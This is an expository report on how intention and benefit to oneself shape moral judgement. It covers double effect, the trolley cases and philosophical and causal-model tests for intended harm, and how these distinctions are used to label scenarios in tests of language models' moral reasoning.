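# Intention and self-benefit in moral judgement, and how they are labelled in tests of machine moral reasoning

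## Intended harm, side effects, accidents and benefit to oneself: the basic distinctions

People judge someone who causes harm not only by how bad the harm is, but also by what the person intended and whether they stood to gain. Philosophers have argued about intention for centuries. Thomas Aquinas, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, defended killing in self-defence provided that the defender does not intend the attacker's death. Psychologists have since measured how much intention and gain affect ordinary moral judgement. More recently, researchers who test language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, have used both to label the stories they give a model. All of this work relies on a few distinctions, which can be introduced by describing a single road death in several ways.

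### End, means, side effect, accident

A driver hits and kills a man. If she hates him and wants him dead for no further purpose, his death is her end. If she bears him no ill will but kills him to inherit his house, his death is a means. Suppose instead that she swerves to avoid five people who have stumbled into the road, knowing that she will hit the man, who is standing on the verge. His death is then a side effect, because she foresees it but it does not help her save the five. If her brakes fail on a hill and the car hits him before she can do anything, his death is an accident, because she neither aimed at it nor foresaw it.

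"Intended harm" here means harm the agent aims at, whether as an end or as a means. It covers the killing from hatred and the killing for the house, but not the other two cases.

Jeremy Bentham made nearly the same distinctions in the eighteenth century. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* he considered several versions of the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot on a stag hunt. If Tyrrel never thought of the king's death, the killing was unintentional. If he aimed at a stag, saw that he was as likely to hit the king, and shot anyway, it was "obliquely" intentional. If he killed the king to plunder the body, he intended the death "mediately", and if he killed from hatred, he intended it "ultimately". Bentham's criterion was whether the prospect of the result was one of the causes that led the person to act. This also distinguishes the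 driver's cases, because the would-be heir would have no reason to accelerate without expecting the man to die, while the driver trying to miss five people would still swerve.

Bentham classed a side effect as a kind of intentional result. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) borrowed his word "oblique" but reserved intention in the strict sense for ends and means. She added that the choice of word hardly matters as long as the distinction is made. This report follows her stricter usage.

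The border between side effect and accident is less sharp than the four versions suggest. Bentham's Tyrrel thinks it as likely as not that he will hit the king, so what he foresees is a risk. Bentham also counts as "unintentional" a case in which Tyrrel thought of the king but saw no danger to him. If a mechanic had warned the driver about her brakes the week before, she still wouldn't be aiming at anyone's death, but "accident" would fit less well, and most people would call her careless. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological evidence, reports that judgements of unintended harm vary with how probable the bad outcome was and whether the person took proper care, neither of which a scheme with only four categories can record.

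### Switch and Footbridge

Much of the research uses sacrificial dilemmas, scenarios in which harming one person would save several. The two best known derive from Foot's case of the driver of a runaway tram. In *The Trolley Problem*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) gave them the form that most later writers use.

In Switch, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen on the track. A passer-by can use a switch to turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. In Footbridge, the trolley is again heading for five workmen, but the passer-by is on a bridge over the track, beside a very heavy man. The passer-by can push the man into the trolley's path, where his body would stop the trolley and he would die. In both cases, if the passer-by acts, one person dies and five live.

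Thomson asked whether the act is permissible. She felt that the bystander may throw the switch, and everyone she asked about the Footbridge case said that one may not push the man. Larger samples show a similar pattern. According to *Virtual Morality*, an experimental study of the gap between moral judgement and action, most people approve of switching and disapprove of pushing.

Intention offers one explanation. If the workman on the side track vanished just before the bystander acted, the bystander could still save the five, so the workman's death is a side effect. If the heavy man vanished, there would be nothing to stop the trolley. Pushing him is therefore instrumental harm, which is harm to one person used as a means of helping others. The doctrine of double effect, which holds that one may sometimes cause as a side effect a harm that one may not cause as a means, can account for both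 answers.

Pushing also takes personal force, meaning that the agent does the harm directly by bodily effort, and throwing a switch does not. Thomson imagined a version in which the passer-by only wobbles the handrail so that the man topples over, and she thought this no more permissible than a shove, which suggests that personal force is not what matters. She explained the difference by rights rather than intention, arguing that toppling a man off a bridge infringes a right of his even if he comes to no harm, whereas turning a trolley onto another track infringes nobody's rights. Anyone who answers yes to Switch and no to Footbridge might be responding to intention, personal force or rights, and we can't tell which from those two answers alone.

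Psychologists have therefore tried to vary the features separately. In *Moral judgment reloaded*, Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014) revised 46 dilemmas from earlier experiments and sorted them by four features: personal force, intention, who benefits, and evitability, meaning whether the victim would have escaped harm had the agent not acted. In Switch and Footbridge, the one person who is killed would have lived.

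### Who gains, and why the agent acts

The driver who swerves to save five strangers gains nothing by it. In a second version, a landslide has carried away the road ahead, and she can keep her car from going over the edge only by swerving into the man on the verge. She has four passengers, so she is one of the five people she saves. In a third version, she is alone in the car and saves only herself. The man's death is a side effect in all three versions, but the second and third also involve self-benefit, which is a gain to the agent from the act, whether or not others gain too and whether or not the gain was the motive.

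If the driver is alone in the car, the exchange also becomes one life for one, so a person who condemns the swerve may be objecting to the selfishness or to the fact that it saves nobody on balance. Christensen and colleagues avoided this ambiguity because the sacrifice saves a larger number in every one of their dilemmas. Their label "self-beneficial" means that the agent's own life is at stake along with other people's. It does not cover the driver alone in her car, so results obtained with it cannot be assumed to apply to her.

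Harm that benefits the person who causes it can also be either a means or a side effect. Foot compared merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous with unemployed gravediggers who passed on the same oil to create orders for graves. Both groups kill for money, but the gravediggers need the deaths, while the merchants could truthfully say that no death was part of their plan. Foot regarded both as murderers, and she pointed out that a believer in double effect need not think the merchants any less wicked. Earning a living could not justify the deaths, whether they were a means or a side effect.

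An agent's motive, what moves her to act, is distinct from both her intention and any benefit she receives. Suppose the driver swerves to save five strangers, and the man on the verge turns out to be an uncle who has left her everything. She profits from the swerve, but the money was not among her reasons for it. If she instead runs a man down to inherit his house and then learns that he had changed his will, she acted for gain but gains nothing. Bentham called motives the causes of intentions and complained that people who speak of a "good intention" rarely make clear whether they are praising the motive or the expected consequences.

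One of Thomson's cases separates a person's motive from the means he uses. A surgeon poisons five patients because they have named him in their wills. He then repents, and finds that he can save them only by cutting up a healthy young man for his organs. He poisoned them out of greed, but he would operate from a decent motive and would lose his legacies, at least for the time being. He would also avoid having murdered five people, which one might count as another kind of gain. Thomson thought it clear that he may not operate. Despite his better motive, he would still be using the young man's death as a means to save the five.

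### Is it permissible, is she to blame, would you do it?

Researchers have asked people quite different questions about cases like these and have often called every answer a "moral judgement". In *Moral Judgments*, a review of the field, Malle (2020) argues that the answers are of distinct kinds.

To ask whether an act is permissible or forbidden is to ask for a standard of conduct, usually for an intentional act that the agent has not yet performed. Blame concerns the person and generally comes up after the harm is done. In the case of the failed brakes, it makes little sense to ask whether it was permissible for the brakes to fail, but one can ask whether the driver is to blame, and the answer may depend on when she last had the car serviced. Kupfer and colleagues conclude that judgements of how wrong an act was depend mainly on what the agent wanted and believed, while blame and punishment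 also increase with the damage. People can also approve of an act without approving of the agent. In one experiment that Kupfer and colleagues describe, participants thought badly of the character of someone who desired to kill one person to save others, even when they judged the killing to be right.

People who answer "Would you do it?" are predicting their own behaviour, and Malle classes their answers as imagined decisions. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013) asked 240 volunteers both "Is it acceptable to…?" and "Would you…?" after each of a series of dilemmas. Participants called the sacrifice acceptable 43% of the time and said they would carry it out 51% of the time, so some were ready to do what they had just called unacceptable. When the victim was a parent, child or sibling, the gap reversed, with 38% finding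 the sacrifice acceptable and 30% willing to carry it out. Because the gap changes direction, answers to one question can't be converted into answers to the other by a fixed correction. The gap can also depend on who is answering. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, a study of 102 students, found that those with stronger psychopathic traits said more often that they would make the sacrifice but were no more likely to call it acceptable.

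Small changes in a question's wording can change people's moral judgements. Christensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged the same transgressions more severely when the question contained "wrong" or "inappropriate" than when it contained "forbidden" or "blameworthy". In logic, an act is permissible exactly when it is not forbidden, but Malle notes that people's ordinary answers do not follow this equivalence. Christensen and colleagues chose a question of the form "Do you [do this] so that…" and call the replies moral judgements, but under Malle's division their data are about imagined choices. Likewise, a language model's yes to "would you push him?" is no evidence about how it would answer "may one push him?", so its answers should be compared with human answers to the same question.

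### Labels and verdicts

Here, a label is the category that researchers assign to a feature of a scenario, for example that a death is a side effect or that the agent benefits. A verdict is a judgement on the act or the agent, for example that the act is permissible or that the agent deserves blame. The same label can go with different verdicts. In 1985 Thomson held that the bystander in the Switch case may turn the trolley, but by 2008, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that he may not. The workman's death is a side effect under both verdicts.

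A test of moral reasoning needs such labels because a tester cannot tell from a yes or no alone which feature of the story produced the answer. If the features are labelled in advance, the tester can compare scenarios that differ in only one of them and see whether the answers change.

The name of a label can mislead. Christensen and colleagues call their two categories of intention "instrumental" and "accidental", but the harms they call accidental are side effects in the terms used here. At one point they describe the accidental kind as an unforeseen side effect. In their example, someone on a boat pushes open an emergency hatch to let in oxygen, and the hatch falls on another person's head. However, each dilemma states what the proposed action will lead to before asking for a decision, so a reader who says yes foresees the death.

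A harder problem is that people's moral verdicts can influence how they label intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who turns a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. Many readers will be inclined to say that this person intended the workman's death, although they would not say so of the bystander in Switch. Yet the workman's death does nothing to save the flower, just as it does nothing to save the five in Switch. If readers describe the two cases differently, it is probably because they disapprove of the choice to save the flower. Motive can have a similar influence. Kupfer and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist Mark Alicke about a speeding driver who causes an accident. Participants thought the driver more reckless and selfish when he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than when he was hurrying to hide an anniversary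 present, though the driving and the crash were the same. The driver's motive may well also influence someone who has to label the harm in that story as foreseen or unforeseen.

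## Philosophical tests for whether a harm is intended

If approval or disapproval of an act can affect how people describe the intention behind it, annotators, who read and label stories, need a test for intention that they can apply without first deciding whether the act was wrong. Philosophers have proposed several, mostly in debates about the doctrine of double effect.

### The doctrine of double effect

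Augustine held that a private person who kills in self-defence acts from too much love of himself. Aquinas defended such killing on the ground that an act can have two effects and the agent may intend only one of them. He added that a defender who uses more force than he needs acts unlawfully, however good his intention. Scholars disagree about how certain the death may be on Aquinas's account. Cavanaugh (1995), in *Aquinas and the Historical Roots of Proportionalism*, argues that Aquinas had in mind a death that is one normal possibility among several, neither inevitable nor accidental. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, reads Aquinas as allowing that a defender may be sure his blow will kill and still not intend the death.

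Later Catholic writers turned the idea into a list of conditions. In Joseph Mangan's version of 1949, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a person may do something that he foresees will have a good and a bad effect, provided that:

1. the act in itself is good or at least morally indifferent;
2. he intends the good effect and not the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not the means of producing the good one;
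4. he has a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

Applying the second and third conditions requires some way of telling what a person intends. The fourth prevents the doctrine from excusing every harm that an agent foresees but doesn't intend. In the encyclopedia's example, a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine can't defend himself by saying that he aimed only to relieve the pain. Many modern defenders of the doctrine also expect the agent to look for less harmful alternatives. Some give up the absolute ban on harm as a means and claim only that such harm needs a stronger justification than an equal harm caused as a side effect.

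Foot thought the doctrine of double effect deserved serious consideration because it explains a contrast that its opponents struggle to explain. In one of her cases, a tram driver can steer away from five men and kill one. In the other, rioters will kill five hostages unless a judge frames an innocent man and has him executed. One man dies and five are saved in both cases, yet most people think the driver may steer and are appalled at the judge. A believer in double effect can point out that only the judge needs the one man's death in order to save the five.

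Foot came to prefer a different explanation from double effect. The driver cannot avoid injuring somebody, so he should injure as few people as possible, whereas the judge could help the five only by injuring someone, and the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to help. To separate the two explanations, she imagined a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas. The process releases lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom the staff cannot move. His death would be of no use to them, so it is a side effect, but Foot thought that making the gas would still wrong him, and that his relatives could probably sue and win. Of the two explanations, only the stricter duty not to injure accounts for that verdict.

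### Two bombers and the three roles of intention

Philosophers usually try out tests of intention on a pair of wartime pilots. *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (McMahan, 2009) describes two physically identical raids. Both pilots fight on the just side and bomb a military facility, destroying it and the children's hospital next to it. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber hits the facility only because that is the best way to produce an explosion large enough to demolish the hospital. He hopes the children's deaths will frighten the enemy government into surrender.

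According to Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, the philosopher Michael Bratman built his own version of the pair on earlier cases. He approached intention through planning, in which he gave it three roles. An intention sets a person problems for further planning, because she has to find a way of doing what she intends. It rules out plans that conflict with it. It also guides her conduct, so that she tracks whether she is succeeding and adjusts if she isn't.

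The children's deaths play all three roles for the terror bomber. He has to work out when the wards will be full. If an advance by ground troops would prompt the enemy to evacuate the hospital, he has a reason to oppose it. If he sees survivors in the rubble, he has a reason to come back with another bomb. The tactical bomber doesn't need to work out when the wards will be full, can support the advance, and has no reason to attack the survivors. Foot noticed the same contrast in her own pair of cases. If the man on the track finds a foothold in the tunnel wall, the driver does not climb down and kill him, but if hanging the innocent man proves difficult, the judge must find another way to kill him.

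In his 1980 lectures, *Morality and Consequences*, Bennett doubted that any of this makes the terror bomber worse. The second bomb matters only if the first might fail, and the doctrine is supposed to hold even when both pilots are certain of the result. The tactical bomber may also use all her skill to overcome political resistance and evade the air defences, and so stay on a path that leads to the children's deaths. Bennett was disputing the moral weight of the difference between the pilots, and did not deny that only the terror bomber has a reason to pursue the survivors.

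An annotator using Bratman's roles would label the terror bomber's killings "intended" and the tactical bomber's "side effect". She would often lack evidence for either label, because a story of five or six sentences seldom includes what the agent would do if the first attempt failed.

### Would the agent be content if the harm did not occur?

A simpler test is to imagine that the harm doesn't happen and ask whether the agent would still have reason to act. The vanishing workman in Switch is an example. Bennett asked whether his bombers would have been less likely to go ahead if they had believed that no civilians would die. The terror bomber should answer yes and the tactical bomber no. Bennett showed that their answers depend on what else we change along with that belief.

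Whether the test separates the two bombers depends on which other beliefs we change when we suppose that each pilot expects no deaths. If we change no others, the terror bomber still believes that his raid will break the enemy's morale, so both pilots go ahead and the test fails to separate them. If we change everything each pilot would infer from the absence of deaths, both stay at home. The terror bomber concludes that morale will hold, and the tactical bomber, who is convinced that nobody could destroy the facility without killing the children, concludes that the facility will survive. To get the expected answers, we have to change only the pilot's beliefs about what would result from the deaths. The terror bomber then cancels because morale depends on the deaths, while the tactical bomber flies because the destruction of the facility doesn't result from them.

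The looser question of whether the agent would welcome news of the harm needs the same care. As Bennett pointed out, the tactical bomber would be glad to hear that many civilians had died, because it would be evidence that her bombs had reached the target. Her gladness is not evidence that she intended the deaths. A better question is whether she would be content if the facility were destroyed and everyone in the hospital lived, and she would be.

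Read this way, the counterfactual test yields the same labels as Bratman's roles: "intended" for the terror bomber and "side effect" for the tactical bomber. It also requires less detail in the story, because the annotator needs to know only how the harm is connected to the goal. Computer scientists have since developed formal versions of the test. Bennett himself found exactly which beliefs separate the pilots, but he could not see why anyone would attach moral importance to them.

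### The closeness problem

He then used the counterfactual test to challenge the claim that the terror bomber intends the children's deaths. The bomber needs the enemy government to believe, until it surrenders, that the children are dead. If their bodies lay motionless for a few months and then miraculously revived, his plan would still have worked. He knows they won't revive, but his plan doesn't require their condition to be permanent. By the counterfactual test, he intends that the children seem dead, and their actually being dead is a side effect.

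Bennett first gave a case in which the same reasoning sounds sensible. A politician breaks up a trade union so that it can't call a strike in December. He is sure the union will never recover, but he would have done the same if he had expected it to recover by spring. It seems right to say that he intended the union to collapse for a month and only foresaw that the collapse would be permanent. But if we accept that, we seem bound to accept the terror bomber's excuse, and that of an arsonist who says he meant the building to be ashes only until the insurers paid. Bennett called these results absurd. He concluded that the idea of a harm "intended as a means" has no firm theoretical basis, and he would not rest a moral principle on it.

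This difficulty, now known as the closeness problem, had already troubled Foot. In a story she borrowed, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, flood water is rising behind him, and the party trapped inside has a stick of dynamite. She thought it ridiculous for them to say that they wanted only to blow him into small pieces and that his death was a further effect, because his death is too close to what they aim at. But she admitted that defenders of the doctrine would find it very hard to say how close an effect must be to count as intended.

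The legal philosopher Charles Fried tried to do without a measure of distance. He argued that stabbing a man or blowing him to atoms simply is harming him, so nobody can intend one without the other. Bennett replied with the example of a man who kills his wife by pulling a trigger, without meaning to kill her. Pulling the trigger and killing her may be one event under two descriptions, but he intended it only under the first. The philosopher Gilbert Harman suggested that we should not divide a person's intention more finely than the person does. A bomber who has never distinguished seeming dead from being dead therefore intends both together. This helps with unreflective bombers, but Bennett noted that asking a bomber the test question could make him aware of the distinction.

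McMahan (1994) pointed out that if a harm counts as intended whenever it is sufficiently close to what someone intends, then killing in self-defence, which Aquinas wanted to permit, probably counts as intended too. Suppose someone's only defence against a murderous attacker is a flame-thrower at short range. Followers of Aquinas say that she intends to stop him and merely foresees that she will kill him. But burning him to death is about as close to stopping him as the terror bomber's killing of the children is to making them seem dead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have found no clear solution.

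An annotator who applied the counterfactual test strictly would label the deaths in both raids "side effect". One who counted close effects as intended would label the deaths "intended" for the terror bomber and "side effect" for the tactical bomber. But she would be relying on her own sense of what is close, and another annotator might well judge the flame-thrower case differently.

### Quinn's harmful direct agency

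Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to defend the doctrine of double effect by asking whether the agent intends to involve the victim, rather than whether he intends the harm. In harmful direct agency, the agent deliberately involves people in something to further his purpose through their involvement, and they are harmed at least partly as a result. In harmful indirect agency, he either intends no such involvement or intends an involvement that does not contribute to the harm. Quinn held that direct agency needs more justification than equally harmful indirect agency, because the direct agent presumes that the victim is available for his purposes.

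Quinn's distinction rules out the terror bomber's defence that he needs the children only to seem dead. He plainly intends his explosion to engulf them, he means to benefit from that, and it kills them. The tactical bomber's plan doesn't require the children to be involved at all. *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014) defends a secular version of the doctrine of double effect built on Quinn's distinction.

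Quinn may not have escaped the closeness problem. In *Quinn on Double Effect*, Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) describe Jack, who wants to be alone with Mary in the library and gets rid of Sam by telling him, falsely, that there is music at the coffeehouse. Jack knows that drunk drivers are racing along the road and foresees that one of them will kill Sam, and one does. By Quinn's definition this is direct agency, because Jack deliberately involved Sam in something to further his own purpose and Sam died as a result. Yet Sam's death does nothing to further that purpose, and Jack's aims have the same structure as the tactical bomber's.

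Quinn could reply that the harm must come from the very aspect of the involvement that served the agent's purpose. Sam's absence from the library served Jack's purpose, but the drive killed Sam. Fischer and his co-authors point out that the terror bomber can then use the same defence, since it served his purpose that the children seemed dead, but the blast that made them seem dead killed them. Quinn still has to say how close the link between involvement and harm must be, because a loose requirement makes the definition cover Jack and a strict one makes it exclude the terror bomber.

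They also describe a bomber whose plane produces an optical illusion as it begins an automatic and irreversible bombing run. He knows the illusion will convince the enemy's leaders. The bombs then kill the civilians, but he doesn't need them to be involved, so his agency is indirect. These killings hardly seem any easier to justify.

McMahan called his 1994 proposal a friendly revision. It starts with the effect on the victim that the agent strictly intends, however narrowly he describes it. The agency is direct if that effect is itself bad for the victim, if the agent believes that it is harmful under some other description, or if he believes that it is enough to cause a significant harm or a high probability of one. The terror bomber's agency is direct because he strictly intends his explosion to reach the children and knows that this will kill them. Jack's would also be direct if he believes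 that sending Sam down that road is enough to kill him, but the agency of the bomber with the optical illusion apparently would still not be. McMahan also had to allow for exceptions. Summoning someone for jury duty deliberately involves her in something that restricts her liberty, but he explained that this is unobjectionable because serving is her duty. In the flame-thrower case, the attacker's guilt excuses the killing.

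An annotator using Quinn's distinction would label the terror bomber's killings "direct" and the tactical bomber's "indirect". For ordinary stories, this distinction is probably easier to apply than a test of whether the agent intends death, because the annotator can usually see whether the plan makes use of the victim. But "direct" is not quite the same as "intended". According to the encyclopedia, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade directly involves himself in his plan to save the others, although defenders of double effect traditionally say that he merely foresees his own death.

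### Loop

Thomson devised a variant of Switch in which these tests give conflicting results. In Loop, the side track curves round and rejoins the main track beyond the five workmen. If the bystander throws the switch, the trolley will hit the one man on the side track and stop. If he weren't there, it would come round and kill the five from the other direction.

The counterfactual test classes the trolley's collision with the man on the side track as a means, because the bystander would have no reason to throw the switch if the man weren't there. Quinn's distinction classes the harm as "direct" for the same reason. A strict annotator would add that the bystander needs the man's body and not his death, and would label the death a side effect. She would then have to label the heavy man's death in Footbridge a side effect too, because the plan would still succeed if he stopped the trolley and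 survived.

Bratman's roles don't settle whether the bystander in Loop intends the man to be hit, since the track carries the trolley to him and she has nothing further to plan. McMahan (2009) supposes that after throwing the switch she discovers that she can free the man before the trolley arrives. If she refuses because she needs him there to stop the trolley, she is guiding her conduct toward the collision, and "intended" is the natural label. If she would free him and let the five die, it is much less clear that she was ever committed to his being hit. Thomson doesn't say which she would do.

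Thomson used Loop against double effect. She thought the bystander may throw the switch in Loop just as in Switch, and that a bit of extra track could not make a major moral difference. If she is right, one may sometimes use a man's body to stop a trolley, and the doctrine does not explain why pushing is wrong. McMahan finds her intuition alien. In his view, a bystander who has sent a trolley at an innocent man must let him out of its path if she can, even if the five will then die, so she should not have sent it at him. Each side appeals to an intuition the other doesn't share, so Loop seems to be weak evidence about permissibility. It is better evidence that annotators who agree about the bombers may still disagree about a new case.

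### Does intention bear on permissibility?

Thomson and T. M. Scanlon have both pressed a more general objection. They grant that the two bombers have different intentions but deny that this affects what the bombers may do. Suppose that a pilot asks whether he may bomb the facility, and we reply that it depends on what he intends. Thomson found this reply odd, as if the pilot had to look inside himself to find out whether he may drop the bombs. She thought the answer depends on the state of the world, including the facility, the hospital and the war. According to the encyclopedia's summary, Scanlon holds that a bad intention can show what was wrong with the agent's reasoning without making an otherwise permissible act impermissible. Bennett similarly thought that intentions matter when we judge people for what they have done, but that a person deciding what to do should not consult a rule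 about them.

Thomson describes Alfred, who buys what he believes is poison and plans to give it to his dying wife to hasten her death. Unknown to him, it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson's view is that he may "surely" give it to her. Scanlon imagines a woman who saves a man she hates only to stop his heir, her political rival, from spending the inheritance on his campaign. Surely she may save him, and telling her to do it for a better reason seems useless, since people cannot choose what to see as a reason.

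McMahan answers that people who wonder whether an act is permissible usually haven't yet formed an intention that they could examine, but the terror bomber already has. He may want to know whether it is permissible to drop the bombs for that reason, and we can sensibly say no. McMahan thinks Scanlon's rescuer does nothing wrong, because keeping money from a political rival is not a wrongful aim, even if it is an unattractive reason for saving a life. Defenders of double effect can forbid acting on wrongful intentions without requiring admirable ones.

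He also argues that Scanlon's point about choice has a false implication. Suppose a man could save a stranger with little effort or risk, but would gain nothing by it and is indifferent to her life. His only reason to save her is one he can't choose to see. If permissibility covered only what he can choose in Scanlon's sense, he would do no wrong by letting her die.

McMahan says that whether Alfred acts permissibly depends on whether we judge by the facts, by Alfred's evidence or by his beliefs. He accepts that Alfred would act impermissibly if he gave his wife the medicine in order to kill her, but holds that we should encourage him to do it if we couldn't get it to her any other way. These claims are consistent, but many readers will find it strange for a theory of permissibility to imply both.

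Frances Kamm objects that the victims have no right that the pilot act only for a good reason, and that his reason doesn't change what happens to them. McMahan replies that the difference between killing and letting die also concerns the agent rather than what happens to the victim. Suppose you may refuse to save a man from a murderer because the recoil of your only gun would break several of your bones. You still may not shoot the man yourself to keep his organs fit for transplant, even though he would die at the same time anyway. Most philosophers who side with Kamm accept this, so they can't dismiss intention merely because it is a fact about the agent.

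In 2009 McMahan thought that double effect had probably become a minority position among moral philosophers. This dispute need not affect annotators, because Thomson and McMahan would agree on how to label each bomber's intention and disagree only about the verdicts. It matters more for scoring answers, because a person or a language model that calls both raids permissible, or condemns both, may have recognised the difference in intention and judged it irrelevant.

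### Purpose, knowledge and Sidgwick

The American Model Penal Code of 1962 distinguishes purpose from knowledge in roughly the way philosophers distinguish intended from foreseen harm. A person causes a result purposely if it is his conscious object to cause it, and knowingly if he is aware that it is practically certain to follow. Either is enough for murder under the Code, so a prosecutor need not establish whether the terror bomber wanted the children dead or only seeming dead, since he was practically certain that they would die. Leaving aside the law of war, an annotator following the Code would label the terror bomber's killings "purpose" and the tactical bomber's "knowledge". If she had doubts about closeness, she could at least record "knowledge" for both.

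In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick proposed that, for exact moral or legal discussion, we should count as intended all the consequences that a person foresees as certain or probable. This removes the closeness problem, because the terror bomber foresees real deaths whatever his plan requires. It also prevents anyone from disowning a foreseen harm by describing his aim narrowly. An annotator using this definition would label both bombers' killings "intended". She would also have to label the deaths in Switch and Footbridge "intended", so her labels could not distinguish those two cases.

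## Computing intention from a causal model

Bennett had to work out which of each pilot's beliefs to change and which to leave alone before the counterfactual test could distinguish his two bombers. A causal model specifies this in advance. It lists the possible events in a story, with an equation for what each depends on. To suppose that an event happens, we overwrite its equation. Whatever depends on that event then changes too, and everything else stays the same.

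### A story as a set of equations

In Switch, let A be 1 if the bystander throws the switch and 0 if she does nothing. Let F be 1 if the five die and 0 if they live. Let H be 1 if the trolley hits the workman on the side track and 0 if it doesn't. For now, "hits" includes "kills". Then F = 1 − A and H = A.

In Footbridge, A is 1 if the passer-by pushes the heavy man, and H = A as before, but F = 1 − H because the five die unless the trolley hits him. The bystander's act in Switch has two separate effects, whereas the push in Footbridge causes the collision, which saves the five. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, used these two causal structures as templates for new dilemmas.

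The model also has to describe the agent's beliefs and values. She assigns a probability to each way the world might be (the switch might be jammed, for example) and a utility to each complete course of events, which is a number for how much she values it. If only deaths matter to her and each counts as −1, throwing the switch has a utility of −1 and doing nothing has a utility of −5. An option's expected utility is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The theory assumes that she picks the option with the highest expected utility.

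### Inferring intention from one act

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) presents a model of how an onlooker who sees what someone does, but not what she values, might infer her intention from the act.

They first took the agent's values as known. They drew the scenario as an influence diagram, a graph of decisions, events and utilities, and found the agent's best plan and the outcome she could foresee from it. They defined her intention as the smallest set of foreseen events whose removal from the diagram would change the best plan. In Switch, the bystander still throws the switch if we remove the workman's fate, but not if we remove the fate of the five, because throwing it would then only kill the workman. She therefore intends to save the five, and the workman's death is a side effect.

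The onlooker's uncertainty about her values comes in through Bayes' rule:

P(I, D, N | A) ∝ P(D, N) × P(I | D, N) × P(A | I)

Here A is the observed act, I the agent's intention, D her desires, and N the norm she follows, which is either that all lives count equally or that loved ones count for more. P(D, N) is the probability the onlooker gave to those desires and that norm before seeing the act. P(I | D, N) is the probability that an agent with them would form the intention, and P(A | I) is the probability that the intention would lead to the act. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the onlooker still has to scale the products to add up to 1. In practice the researchers drew desires and norms at random, computed what each imaginary agent would do, and discarded those whose act differed from the observed one. The proportion of the remaining agents who intended harm is the onlooker's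 estimate of the probability that the real agent did.

This suggests a reason besides disapproval why readers might say that someone who turns a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman intended the workman's death. They may reason that few people value a flower above a life, so someone who makes this choice is more likely than most to have wanted the man dead.

Kleiman-Weiner and his co-authors combined two scores between 0 and 1 to predict judgements of permissibility. The first, weighted 0.8, falls as a harmful intention becomes more probable. The second, weighted 0.2, rises with the number of lives saved on balance. With their settings, an act that saves four lives on balance and has a 10% chance of a harmful intention scores about 0.80, while an act that loses four lives on balance and has a 60% chance of a harmful intention scores about 0.13.

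They compared the model with the answers of 100 people recruited online, who read 11 versions of Switch in which a man called Hank threw the switch. The people on the tracks were one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. Participants said whether the act was permissible, whether Hank did it in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track. In every version, they were more inclined to say that he acted to save people than to kill them. They attributed an intention to kill most often when he saved no lives on balance or sent the trolley towards his brother. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97, and at 0.95 when the researchers cut its adjustable parameters from five to three.

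The fit is close, but it is weak evidence about means and side effects. The side track led away from the main track in all 11 versions, so nobody's death could help to stop the trolley. The experiment tested how people guess at hidden desires. For Loop, the researchers relied on an earlier finding that people judge throwing the switch less permissible than in Switch. The model implies a difference in the same direction because it classes hitting the man in Loop as intended, but the researchers did not test the size of that difference.

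### The definition of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner

Instead of removing an event, one can guarantee it. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), an outcome is intended, roughly, if the agent would have no reason to prefer her act were the outcome going to happen anyway. More exactly, she intends to affect a set of outcomes O by doing a if some set O′, which contains O and may contain more, meets two conditions. The first is:

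Σ Pr(s) × u(s, a) ≤ max Σ Pr(s) × u(s, a′, O′ ← O′ₐ)

Each s is one way the world might be, Pr(s) is the probability the agent gives it before acting, and Σ sums over all s. The term u(s, a) is the utility of what follows if she does a in s. The symbol a′ stands for an alternative act, and "max" selects the best alternative from a reference set, REF(a), which the model builder has to choose. O′ ← O′ₐ sets every outcome in O′ to what it would have been had she done a. The left side is the expected utility of her act. The right side is the highest expected utility she could get from doing something else if the outcomes in O′ came about regardless.

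The second condition, minimality, requires that no smaller set contained in O′, including the empty set, passes the first condition. Without it, we could add any side effect to a set that already passes and call it intended.

O′ may need to be larger than O because people can have several reasons for one act. In one of the paper's examples, Louis plants a bomb that will kill both Rufus and Sibella, and each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would get 50 by leaving the bomb at home and 100 by planting it, so he would still plant it. The same holds for Sibella. He would have nothing to gain from the bomb only if both deaths were guaranteed. Only the set of both deaths passes the test, so he intends both.

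A further clause identifies which result the agent wants. It must be one she thinks possible and the best for her of those her act might produce. If a patient dies in a risky operation, the surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but the result he intended was survival. In Switch and Footbridge, as set out here, each act has only one possible result, so this clause makes no difference in either case.

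### The calculation for Switch and Footbridge

Acting has a utility of −1 in both cases. The only alternative is to do nothing, and the table gives the utility of doing nothing when we fix various outcomes as they would have been if the agent had acted.

| Outcome forced while the agent does nothing | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | −5 | −5 |
| The trolley hits the one | −6 | −1 |
| The five live | 0 | 0 |
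| The trolley hits the one and the five live | −1 | −1 |

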